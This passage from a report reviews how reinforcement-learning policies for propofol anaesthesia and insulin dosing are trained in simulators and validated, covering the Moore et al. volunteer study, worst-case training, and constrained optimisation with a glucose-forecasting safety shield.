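Before collecting any evidence, the team judges whether the evidence it plans to collect would be sufficient if all went as expected (step six). It can submit this plan to the FDA through a Q-Submission, the agency's procedure for giving feedback before an application. The team then carries out the plan (step seven) and judges the actual results (step eight), including how far the predictions are from the limit. A simulated 3.9% of the day in hypoglycaemia would not be reassuring, because an earlier version of this simulator greatly underestimated hypoglycaemia. A simulated 0.5% might be reassuring if the team can also show that the simulator's remaining error is much smaller than the gap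 between 0.5% and the limit. In step nine, the team reports on the model's credibility, which the FDA wants kept separate from the results of the simulation study.

The procedure assesses the simulator. A second FDA document, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), is relevant to the policy because it covers devices that adjust treatment automatically using sensor readings, such as insulin pumps, anaesthesia machines and ventilators. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises developers to discuss such algorithms with the agency through a Q-Submission. A notice on the document mentions new quality-management rules from February 2026, but these concern how manufacturers run their operations and do not address learned policies.

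Neither document settles what to do when the same simulator is used for both training and testing. A team should at least test the policy on virtual patients kept out of training, which is hard to do well with only 30 patients. A second simulator from different developers would be a more demanding test. Visentin describes one from a group in Cambridge, fitted to glucose and insulin data from people with type 1 diabetes, with different equations and different weaknesses. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the UVA/Padova model would probably lose some of its advantage in the second simulator. If it did well in both, the reason could still be an error that the two models share. Several teams could easily omit the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity, for example, as the early UVA/Padova versions did.

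## Propofol anaesthesia: from simulated patients to fifteen volunteers

Engineers designed the algorithm used in the 20-adult insulin trial and tested it in the simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, by Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), the program instead learned to dose by trial and error on a simulated patient. The researchers then used the finished policy to anaesthetise fifteen healthy volunteers at Stanford.

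Anaesthetists infuse propofol into a vein to make patients unconscious and keep them that way. A patient given too little may become aware during the operation, which happens in roughly one case in 800 and can be traumatic. Too much depresses breathing and blood pressure. Propofol acts and wears off quickly, so a program can correct its doses as it goes if it can measure how deeply unconscious the patient is.

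### An index of depth and a model of the drug

The measurement came from the bispectral index (BIS), a number between 0 and 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity, recorded through sensors on the scalp. A reading of 100 means normal wakefulness and 0 means no electrical activity. The developers of the proprietary formula fitted it statistically to observations of how sedated people behaved, so BIS measures consciousness indirectly. Facial muscle activity can raise it, natural sleep can lower it, and the monitor smooths its readings over at least 15 seconds.

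To simulate a patient, Moore and colleagues needed to calculate BIS from the doses given so far. As pharmacologists usually do, they first used a pharmacokinetic model to calculate where the drug goes in the body, then a pharmacodynamic model to calculate its effect there.

The pharmacokinetic model has three compartments. Propofol enters the central one, which includes the blood, and moves back and forth between it and two groups of tissues, one that takes up the drug rapidly and one that does so slowly. With *x* for the amount of drug in a compartment and *u* for the infusion rate, the equations are

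$$\dot x_c = u - (k_{c0} + k_{cr} + k_{cs})\,x_c + k_{rc}\,x_r + k_{sc}\,x_s$$

$$\dot x_r = k_{cr}\,x_c - k_{rc}\,x_r, \qquad \dot x_s = k_{cs}\,x_c - k_{sc}\,x_s$$

The subscripts give the direction of flow, so *k<sub>cr</sub>* is the fraction of the central amount that moves to the rapid compartment per minute. The rates depend on the patient's age, sex, height and weight. Propofol leaves the body only through metabolism, at rate *k<sub>c0</sub>*. A policy can therefore deepen anaesthesia by infusing more propofol, but can lighten it only by stopping the infusion and waiting.

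Propofol acts in the brain, and the effect on BIS peaks about 2.7 minutes after an injection. To reproduce this delay the model has a fourth compartment, the effect site, which is so small that it takes no noticeable amount of drug from the others. Its concentration follows the blood's:

$$\dot c_e = k_{e0}\left(\frac{x_c}{V_c} - c_e\right)$$

where *V<sub>c</sub>* is the volume of the central compartment. Moore and colleagues set *k<sub>e0</sub>* to 0.17 per minute, which also covers the delay in the BIS monitor. If the blood concentration stayed constant, the effect site would close half of the remaining gap every 4.1 minutes (ln 2 / 0.17).

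For the second stage, they trained a small neural network to convert the effect-site concentration into BIS. The data came from an earlier study of 18 young, healthy volunteers, whose responses to the same concentration differed widely. The network learned the median curve, so the simulated patient responded like a typical volunteer in that study.

Among the same 18 people, *k<sub>e0</sub>* ranged from 0.08 to 0.25, which corresponds to half-times of 8.7 to 2.8 minutes.

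### Fifty million simulated anaesthetics

Every five seconds, the policy receives the difference between the smoothed BIS reading and the target, and the change in that difference over the last 15 seconds. It then chooses one of 15 infusion rates between 0 and 6 millilitres per minute (up to 60 mg of propofol per minute). The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between BIS and its target.

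This reward penalises an error of ten points towards waking as much as an error of ten points towards dangerously deep anaesthesia. It does not include blood pressure, and it is used without the separate constraint that a constrained Markov decision process would have. *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning* (Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad, 2015) later combined the errors in BIS and blood pressure into one signal and tested the resulting policy on 30 simulated patients.

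Moore and colleagues used Q(λ), a version of the *Q*(*s*, *a*) method from the insulin example, and stored all the estimates in a table. Q(λ) applies each correction to a whole chain of earlier actions at once, with less weight for older ones, instead of passing it back one step at a time. They gave each of the two inputs three scores between 0 and 1 for how well it fit "negative", "near zero" and "positive". They then divided each of the six scores into ten bands, so the table had a million entries for every infusion rate.

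The table's design probably made the task harder, because it has only one entry for "on target and steady" and so only one infusion rate for that state, whether the target is 40 or 60 and however strongly the patient responds to propofol. A patient who needs more than this rate drifts above the target until the error reaches an entry with a higher rate.

The discount factor is also surprisingly low, at 0.69 per five-second step. A reward one minute away counts for about 1% of an immediate one, yet the drug takes nearly three minutes to reach its peak effect. The algorithm therefore had to learn almost entirely from the first signs of each dose's effect. Moore and colleagues suggest trying methods that maximise reward over a longer window.

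The program trained on one prototype patient, a 21-year-old man who was 170 cm tall and weighed 75 kg. Each episode began with a random BIS target and random amounts of propofol already in his body, and lasted 5,000 simulated seconds. The program ran 50 million episodes in about a week on a desktop computer. This would have taken nearly 8,000 years with a real patient, and Moore and colleagues expected the policy to dose "arbitrarily" badly at first.

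The prototype varied only *k<sub>e0</sub>*. At the start of each episode, the program drew a new value within 25% of 0.17 (about 0.13 to 0.21) and hid it from the policy. The same injection lowered BIS to 76.5 at the slow end of this range and 54.4 at the fast end, roughly the difference between sedation and surgical anaesthesia. But the range is only about half as wide as the one measured in the 18 volunteers. In the slowest volunteer, the drug would have taken effect later than in any simulated patient used in training.

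Moore and colleagues then tested the policy on a more varied set of 1,000 virtual patients, who differed in age, sex, height, weight, *k<sub>e0</sub>* and sensitivity to propofol. The readings contained random noise, and simulated surgery disturbed the patients at unpredictable moments, usually by rousing them. Each episode lasted four hours, with 80 minutes at each of three BIS targets (40, 50 and 60). The median absolute error was 3.33% of the target, and BIS stayed within 5 points of the target for 82.4% of the time. Both figures met goals that the team had set after reviewing three earlier studies of automatic anaesthesia.

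They had based the variation among these simulated patients on descriptions in the literature, and they admit that "the accuracy of the Patient Variability Model was not verified prior to this study." In this report's terms, they mean that nobody had validated it. The test showed that the policy could handle the kinds and sizes of patient differences that the team had assumed. On this basis, the principal clinical investigator approved testing in people.

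### Fifteen volunteers

The volunteers were mostly students, with an average age of 21. The registry entry, Stanford University's *Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Control System for Administering Patient-Specific Anesthesia*, excluded smokers, people with neurological or psychiatric disorders and anyone who had more than two drinks a day. The volunteers lay in an operating room but did not have surgery. An anaesthesiologist started the program with a target of 40 or 60, chosen at random. After 15 minutes at the target, the team applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery, then watched for another 15 minutes before switching to the other target.

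The table compares the results with the goals and the simulation. "Wobble" is the typical distance of a person's error from their own median error. The summary columns are the paper's own, and the columns beside them are recalculated from its results for each volunteer.

| Measure | Goal | 1,000 virtual patients | Target 60, summary | Target 60, from individual results | Target 40, summary | Target 40, from individual results |
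|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | at most 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Wobble | at most 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Time within 5 BIS points | at least 80% | 82.4% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 79.0% | 67.2% |

(The times are medians across people. The errors and wobble are medians for the virtual patients and means for the volunteers.)

At target 60, the volunteers did about as well as the virtual patients on either calculation. At target 40, Moore and colleagues report that the policy narrowly missed its goals for wobble and for time near the target. Their summary figures support this, but it is hard to reconcile with the individual results, in which all fifteen volunteers exceeded the limit on wobble and only two spent 80% of the time within 5 points of the target. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Its summary figures for error and wobble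 are identical to those in a first report, *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Panousis and colleagues, 2010), so they may come from an earlier analysis than the individual results.

Part of the difference between the targets arises because errors are expressed as percentages of the target, so an error of 3 BIS points is 7.5% at a target of 40 but 5% at 60. This cannot explain the drop in time within 5 points of the target, which Moore and colleagues suspect is due to the properties of propofol. At high concentrations the curve from propofol to BIS flattens, so lowering BIS by each further point takes more of the drug. After the infusion stops, propofol stored in other tissues also keeps flowing back into the blood. The policy receives only the error and its recent change, so its inputs do not indicate which part of the curve the patient is on. Moore and colleagues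 propose adding the BIS level as an input.

The simulator contained the same flattening curve, but the published simulation results combine all three targets, so any weakness at 40 may not show in the average. The virtual patients were also too similar. Half of them had errors between 3.17% and 3.50%, whereas the volunteers ranged from 5.7% to 17.2% at target 40. Recordings of 30 minutes would produce some of this extra scatter, but probably not all of it.

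### A cold, a syringe and natural sleep

The largest error, 17.2%, came from a volunteer who coughed violently at target 40 and later admitted to having a cold. Excluding this volunteer lowers the average error at that target only to 9.0%. In another session, someone loaded a new syringe and misconfigured the pump, which cut the recording short. The policy caused neither event, but coughing and pump faults also occur in operating theatres, and the simulator included neither.

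The drug model was often wrong. During each session, the computer used it to predict BIS from the doses so far and the volunteer's age, sex, height and weight. In most of the target-40 sessions, the prediction differed clearly from the measurement. It was too high for some volunteers and too low for others, and the size of the error changed within a session. Moore and colleagues found no systematic bias, but that does not make the predictions accurate for an individual patient.

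The policy performed fairly well despite these errors because it acts on measured BIS and never uses the prediction. If a volunteer is unusually sensitive, BIS falls below the target and the policy reduces the infusion. Most volunteers stayed reasonably close to their targets, although the model-error bound for a simulator this inaccurate would allow almost any outcome. Feedback explains much of this difference, because it can correct a wrong dose as long as the drug acts soon, the measurement is reliable and the correction does not come too late.

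In pilot sessions, the correction came too late, and BIS swung above and below the target in some volunteers. The team blamed software filters, which smoothed out the noise in BIS but added to the drug's lag of about two and a half minutes, so the policy was responding to a state that had already passed. The team reduced the smoothing and introduced the scores for "negative", "near zero" and "positive" described above, which made the policy less responsive to brief fluctuations. The fifteen volunteers therefore tested a design that the team had already corrected after trying it on people, and some of them still showed what the paper calls an undesirable degree of oscillation.

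An unusual failure occurred when the target BIS rose from 40 to 60. The policy correctly stopped the infusion to let the volunteer become less deeply unconscious. In one session, the predicted BIS climbed to nearly 87, close to full wakefulness, while the measured BIS stayed around 40 for ten minutes. The clinicians guessed that the volunteer had fallen asleep. When someone called out "wake up" and briefly shook the volunteer's shoulder, the measured BIS rose rapidly to the predicted level and the policy restarted the infusion.

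Moore and colleagues think this happened to five of the eight volunteers who went from 40 to 60. A clinician had to rouse all five before the session could continue. Surgery would normally prevent such sleep, so the problem may not arise in patients. But training in this simulator could not have prepared the policy for it, because the simulated BIS depended on propofol, simulated surgery and noise, not on sleep.

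The results therefore reflect human supervision as well as the policy. The policy also had no reliable way to handle a long loss of the BIS signal, and Moore and colleagues say that it was not ready for general clinical use on its own. A shield is one of the parts it would still need. The policy was also slow, taking about 12.5 minutes to bring a volunteer to a steady depth, because the reward penalises overshooting the target. An anaesthetist instead gives a large first dose and corrects the overshoot afterwards.

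Moore and colleagues did not let the policy keep learning during the sessions because they thought an ethics board would more readily accept a fixed policy. They had no control group and compared the results with published figures for other controllers. The study shows that a policy learned in simulation can keep healthy young people at a chosen BIS under supervision, but not that it does this better than an anaesthetist or an ordinary controller.

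### Average patients and worst cases

Drawing a new *k<sub>e0</sub>* for every episode is a simple form of *domain randomisation*. The designers change the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that a policy cannot succeed by exploiting the details of one virtual patient. If *m* stands for a virtual patient and *P* for the distribution from which the program draws them, the policy solves

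$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\left[V^\pi_m\right]$$

This is still an average, and a policy can do well on it while doing badly for rare patients. *Robust* or worst-case training replaces the average with the worst patient in a set *M*:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in M} V^\pi_m$$

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a program must choose one constant infusion rate for all patients, without feedback. BIS starts at 100 and the target is 50. Each milligram per minute lowers BIS by 5 points in an average patient, by 8 in a sensitive one and by 4.5 in a resistant one. In training, 80% of the patients are average, 10% sensitive and 10% resistant.

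| Infusion rate | Sensitive | Average | Resistant | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/min (best on average) | BIS 20 | BIS 50 | BIS 55 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 8 mg/min (best in the worst case) | BIS 36 | BIS 60 | BIS 64 | 10.8 | 14 |

Domain randomisation yields a rate of 10 mg per minute, which puts the average patient exactly on target but leaves the sensitive one far too deeply anaesthetised. Worst-case training yields 8 mg per minute, the rate at which the sensitive and the resistant patient are equally far from the target. The largest error falls by more than half, but the mean error triples, because protecting the one patient in ten who is sensitive leaves the eight in ten who are average with a BIS of 60.

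Both answers depend on which training patients the designers choose. If half of them were sensitive, 40% average and 10% resistant, domain randomisation would give a rate of 6.25 mg per minute and leave the average patient's BIS at 69. Worst-case training ignores how common each kind of patient is, but its answer depends on which kinds are included. A patient whose BIS falls by 10 points per milligram would end up at 20 under the worst-case rate of 8. Adding this patient to the set lowers the rate to 6.9 and raises the average patient's BIS to about 66. Widening the set to cover every patient may therefore produce a policy that suits few of them.

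Feedback reduces the loss from this compromise, because the program can observe a patient's response and adjust. The compromise is then mostly about how to dose in the first few minutes, before the response is visible, and how strongly to react to errors afterwards. A memory of past doses and readings reduces the loss further, but the only history Moore and colleagues' policy used was the change over the last 15 seconds.

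A *robust Markov decision process* extends the worst case to every step. For each state and action there is a set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of possible transition probabilities instead of a single known one, and the value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right]$$

An algorithm can solve this much as it solves the ordinary problem, by working backwards from later states. But the formula lets the patient change at every step, for example by being sensitive while BIS is too low and resistant while it is too high. No real patient would always change for the worse like this. Requiring the patient to stay the same throughout would be more realistic, but it makes the problem much harder to solve in general. Patients do change somewhat, though. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (2025) notes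 that the way a patient distributes and metabolises a drug can change significantly within a short time.

The same approach works for safety limits. A robust constrained policy has to keep the expected cost below the limit for every patient in the set, not just on average, so it can't meet the limit by concentrating harm in a few patients. Conventional control engineers have also long designed for uncertainty. *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* describes controllers that aim to stay stable despite uncertainty about how the patient responds. All of these methods still require knowing how much patients differ, which Moore and colleagues had not checked.

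### Deep learning and the next trials

Later researchers replaced the table with neural networks and randomised more of the patient. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied age, height, weight, *k<sub>e0</sub>* and the two parameters of the effect curve. Instead of fitting a network to that curve, they used the Hill function,

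$$y = \frac{c_e^{\,h}}{C^{\,h} + c_e^{\,h}}$$

where *y* runs from 0 (conscious) to 1 (brain death), *C* is the concentration with half the maximum effect and *h* sets how steep the curve is. *C* ranged from 2 to 6, so the most resistant virtual patient needed three times the concentration of the most sensitive one to reach the halfway point.

Their policy also receives the target depth and an estimate of how the effect-site concentration is about to change. Including the target lets the policy settle on different infusion rates for different depths. The training method runs 16 simulated episodes, keeps the best 30% and adjusts the network so that the actions in those episodes become more likely. All 16 episodes use the same patient. If each used a different one, the best 30% would mostly be episodes with the easiest patients, and the policy would learn little about the difficult ones.

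On 1,000 test patients, the learned policy's median absolute error was 1.7%, against 3.4% for a PID controller, a standard industrial method that sets the dose from the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy, because the team tuned the PID controller by a rule of thumb on a single generic patient, as they acknowledge. The worst cases under both controllers oscillated. The test patients came from the same ranges as the training patients. The range for *k<sub>e0</sub>* was 0.128 to 0.213, almost exactly Moore and colleagues' training range, so six years after the volunteer study the simulation still excluded a person with a value of 0.08.

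The group later ran a newer version on recordings from nine real operations, where it recommended doses similar to the anaesthetists'. This gives some reassurance that the policy would avoid large mistakes, but little evidence of how well it would control BIS, because the recorded BIS values were responses to the anaesthetists' doses, not the policy's.

Most of the work since then has stayed in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* covers work up to August 2025, and its table lists the reinforcement learning controllers from 2023 to 2025 as simulation studies. One of them, *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023), tries to keep the policy close to clinicians' own dosing. Another, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025),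 controls several drugs together, since anaesthetists rarely use propofol alone. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control* describes a policy that doses the painkiller remifentanil as well as propofol. It reports performance only comparable to that of a PID controller tuned with an optimisation algorithm. The learned policy had the broader task, but the result suggests that some earlier policies outperformed PID controllers partly because those controllers were poorly tuned.

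Ordinary controllers also have far more clinical evidence. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports on a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients, in which programs adjusted the drug according to BIS. APSF's *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, which appears to summarise the same analysis, reports that these systems increased time in the target range by 17.6% and reduced time with BIS below 40. The systems were not specifically reinforcement learning systems. A learned policy would have to improve on these controllers, which is harder than improving on manual dosing.

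Trials of learned policies in patients have begun to appear in registries. CenterWatch's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025) describes a company-sponsored trial with 164 participants at five Chinese hospitals, which started in May 2025. According to Clinical Trials Finder, the drug is ciprofol, a newer relative of propofol, and an AI model controls it in one group and experienced anaesthesiologists in the other. The stated hypothesis is that the professionals are "not inferior" to the AI, but a trial meant to show that the AI is safe should test the reverse. The entry gives no results, and Moore and colleagues' study may still be the only one with published results in which a policy learned this way chose people's anaesthetic doses.

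*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 8,532 registered studies, describes a second trial that goes further in removing the doctor. The randomised trial compares fully autonomous ciprofol dosing with dosing by experienced anaesthesiologists during surgical abortion. The survey characterises reinforcement learning as continuously adapting to patient feedback, but a policy can also be fixed, as the one at Stanford is. Which kind this trial uses matters, because a policy that still updates itself in the operating theatre is learning by trial and error on patients, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

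A more cautious trial in Beijing, registered as MedPath's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, plans to enrol 40 patients. The program only suggests doses of propofol and remifentanil, and the anaesthesiologist decides. The main outcome is time with BIS between 40 and 60 in the trial's description, but time with blood pressure in range in its formal list of outcomes. The investigators will need to settle which it is before they begin, because propofol lowers both BIS and blood pressure, and a policy can improve one outcome at the expense of the other.

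## Insulin dosing under safety constraints

Moore and colleagues trained their anaesthesia policy without a safety constraint and relied on clinicians in the room to step in. A person using an insulin pump at home has no clinician present, so researchers have tried to build safety into training. They usually start from the constrained Markov decision process, with its limit *d* on expected cost. To meet this limit, most methods either add a penalty for cost and keep adjusting its weight, or check each change to the policy against the limit.

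### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one in which every unit of cost takes away λ units of reward:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Here *J<sub>R</sub>* is the policy's expected total reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* its expected total cost. With a fixed λ, somebody would have to guess in advance how large the penalty needs to be. The Lagrangian method adjusts it during training instead:

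$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

The penalty λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The learning rate η sets how fast it changes. λ never drops below zero, because a negative penalty would reward harm.

Kwon and colleagues used a limit of 100 and a rate of 0.035 in their diabetes experiments. To illustrate the rule with these values, we can imagine a policy that incurs a cost of 160 a day when it ignores cost, and assume that each unit of λ lowers this by 45 once the policy has adapted.

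| Round | λ | Expected cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160 | +2.10 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 65.5 | −1.21 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 119.8 | +0.69 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 88.6 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 106.6 | +0.23 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 96.2 | −0.13 |

λ closes in on 1.33, where the expected cost is exactly 100, but the policy breaks the limit in every other round on the way. Real training is less tidy. The policy has only partly adapted when λ changes again, the program has to estimate *J<sub>C</sub>* from a limited number of episodes, and software often rescales the steps.

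### Checking each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit *d* at each policy update. It uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then takes the step that it estimates will raise reward the most while keeping the estimated cost within *d* and the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones. The steps that meet this last condition form a trust region, so called because estimates made under the old policy are reliable only near it.

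Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, one for lunch doses and one for dinner doses, and an expected cost of 98.2 against a limit of 100. Raising the lunch number by one unit adds 4 to the reward and 3 to the cost. Raising the dinner number by one unit adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The trust region allows any step of length 1 or less. The step that most increases the reward is 0.8 units of lunch and 0.6 of dinner, which gains 5 but raises the cost to 100.6. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead takes a step of 0.6 units of lunch and 0.8 of dinner, which gains 4.8 and raises the cost to 100. If no allowed step can bring the cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost. The true cost can still end up above the limit because CPO estimates it from limited data and assumes it changes linearly.

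Both methods constrain an average, *J<sub>C</sub>*, so they would allow the earlier policy that leaves three people in 100 with low glucose all day. The average also covers only the virtual patients used in training. Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on diabetes treatment, describes a stricter requirement. Its algorithm personalises a bolus calculator, the formula many people use to work out a mealtime dose, and must avoid dangerously low glucose with high confidence. This protects against a favourable estimate based on too little data, but how well it protects an individual at a given time depends on how the designers write the requirement.

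The size of the limit matters as much as the method that enforces it. In Kwon and colleagues' published cost formula, a steady glucose of 60 mg/dL adds 0.525 per five-minute step. If their limit of 100 applies to the daily total, as their one-day training episodes suggest, it would permit nearly 16 hours at 60 mg/dL. A clinician who wants glucose below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the day would allow under an hour. A policy can therefore satisfy this constraint and still be clinically unsafe, even for the patient it trained on.

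### One training patient and nine others

Kwon and colleagues ran their experiments in GlucoSim, a simulator that modifies the 30 virtual patients of Simglucose, the open copy of the UVA/Padova simulator. For type 1 diabetes, they doubled the rate of carbohydrate absorption and reduced insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make glucose harder to control. For type 2 diabetes, they gave the same virtual patients more weight, strong insulin resistance and some insulin production of their own, in one version with a pump and in another without. They did not compare the modified patients with real ones.

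The policy does not change the background insulin. Every five minutes it can recommend a bolus (a single dose of rapid insulin), some carbohydrate, both or neither. GlucoSim blocks boluses when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between them and allows at most eight a day. These rules give some protection even to the policies that the team calls unshielded. Real patients would have that protection only if their device followed the same rules.

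The team compared eight algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO use the penalty method. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that keep each policy update small. The other five are CPO, PCPO, CUP, CRPO and FOCOPS. PCPO and CUP improve the reward and then pull the policy back towards the limit. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and FOCOPS solves a constrained update with simpler calculations than CPO's.

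For each of the three diabetes settings and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults), the team trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient for five million steps, equivalent to more than 47 years of decisions. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds, then tested the policies for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in the same group. The results below are averages over all settings and ages. The risk index is a standard score that rises as glucose moves away from a healthy level, and rises faster for lows than for highs.

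| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
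| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned a usable policy, so its results can't be used to judge how well it works on new patients. The other seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on unseen patients, which for CPO is about two and a half hours a day. Kwon and colleagues regard a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safe. All seven met both criteria on the training patient but neither on the unseen patients.

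Training on one patient probably explains much of this. Both sets of results appear to come from seven-day runs, so the longer test is not the explanation. But the experiment cannot show how much the single patient matters, because it does not also train policies on several patients, as Moore and colleagues did for propofol with domain randomisation. The same 30 virtual patients would have allowed this comparison. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* splits them into 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. Kwon and colleagues justify using a single patient by the scarcity of data in practice, and argue that it keeps the algorithm from memorising many people's physiology. However, training on 47 years of one patient's data could also let the algorithm memorise that patient's physiology.

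The nine test patients may also be harder to treat than the training patient, in which case time in range would fall even for a policy that transferred perfectly. Training a separate policy for each test patient would test this by showing how well each can do at best. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* trains a separate policy for each virtual patient and reports a median time in range of 87.45%. This is close to CPO's 87.3% on its training patient, which hints that many virtual patients can do this well with a policy of their own. The evidence is weak because the two studies use different versions of the patients and different kinds of control.

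Kwon and colleagues' results show that satisfying a constraint on one virtual patient is poor evidence of satisfying it on the next. This makes most published scores hard to interpret, because testing on the training patient is common. Their data don't establish their stronger claim that the gap is a structural limitation of enforcing constraints during training.

### How the shield works

To protect the unseen patients, the team left the policies unchanged and added a shield. The shield relies on a neural network that forecasts glucose over the next two hours for any proposed combination of bolus and carbohydrate. The network has learned a small set of typical glucose responses. For a new patient, it forecasts using the blend of these responses that best fits the patient's recent data. Finding that blend takes a quick least-squares calculation and no retraining.

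At every decision, the shield first looks at current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and against any insulin. This rule needs no forecast.
- From 60 up to 80 mg/dL, it switches forecasting off and lets the policy act.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the policy's most probable boluses, combines each with every available amount of carbohydrate and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination whose forecast dips below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180. If it finds no danger, it leaves the policy's choice alone.

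For example, the woman at lunch has a glucose of 150. Suppose the policy favours seven units, but the forecast for that dose falls to a low of 72, so the shield penalises it. If the forecast for five units falls only to 88 and stays under the upper threshold, five units becomes the likely choice.

The shield does not forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a low is closest, because Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made it recommend rescue carbohydrate repeatedly. GlucoSim limits the risk by refusing boluses below 70 regardless of the shield. But a patient at 75 and falling can still receive insulin chosen by the policy, with no forecast to check the dose.

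The implemented shield also has a rule that the main description leaves out. Whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, the shield penalises every bolus above the two smallest sizes, whatever the forecast. This rule acts as a fixed cap on insulin for most of the day and could account for a good part of the benefit. Kwon and colleagues do not test the cap and the forecasts separately.

### Penalised actions can still happen

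The shield does not delete a dangerous action. It multiplies the action's probability by *e* to the power β, where β is −5, −10 or −15 depending on the algorithm, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)}, \qquad M(s,a) = \beta \text{ if } a \text{ is flagged, otherwise } 0$$

If the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a β of −5 reduces the dangerous bolus to about 6%. If the policy instead starts at 99.9% and 0.1%, the same β leaves the dangerous bolus at 87%. A β of −10 reduces it to about 4%, and −15 to 0.03%. The shield is therefore weakest when the policy is confidently wrong, as could well be the case for a policy trained on 47 years of another patient's data.

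The same formula can also shift probability towards unchecked actions. The shield forecasts outcomes only for the boluses that are most probable under the policy, so if it flags all of them, the boluses it hasn't checked gain probability. When glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the cap blocks any large boluses among these, but no safeguard blocks them above 180 mg/dL.

### What changed with the shield

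The table gives the change in time in range on unseen patients, followed by the change in glucose variability, both in percentage points. Variability here is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
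| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

In one of the best results, CPO with the shield kept glucose in range 95% of the time for unseen type 2 patients with a pump. The gains are smaller in type 1 diabetes. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average across all eight algorithms is 4.5. Their figure roughly matches the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse.

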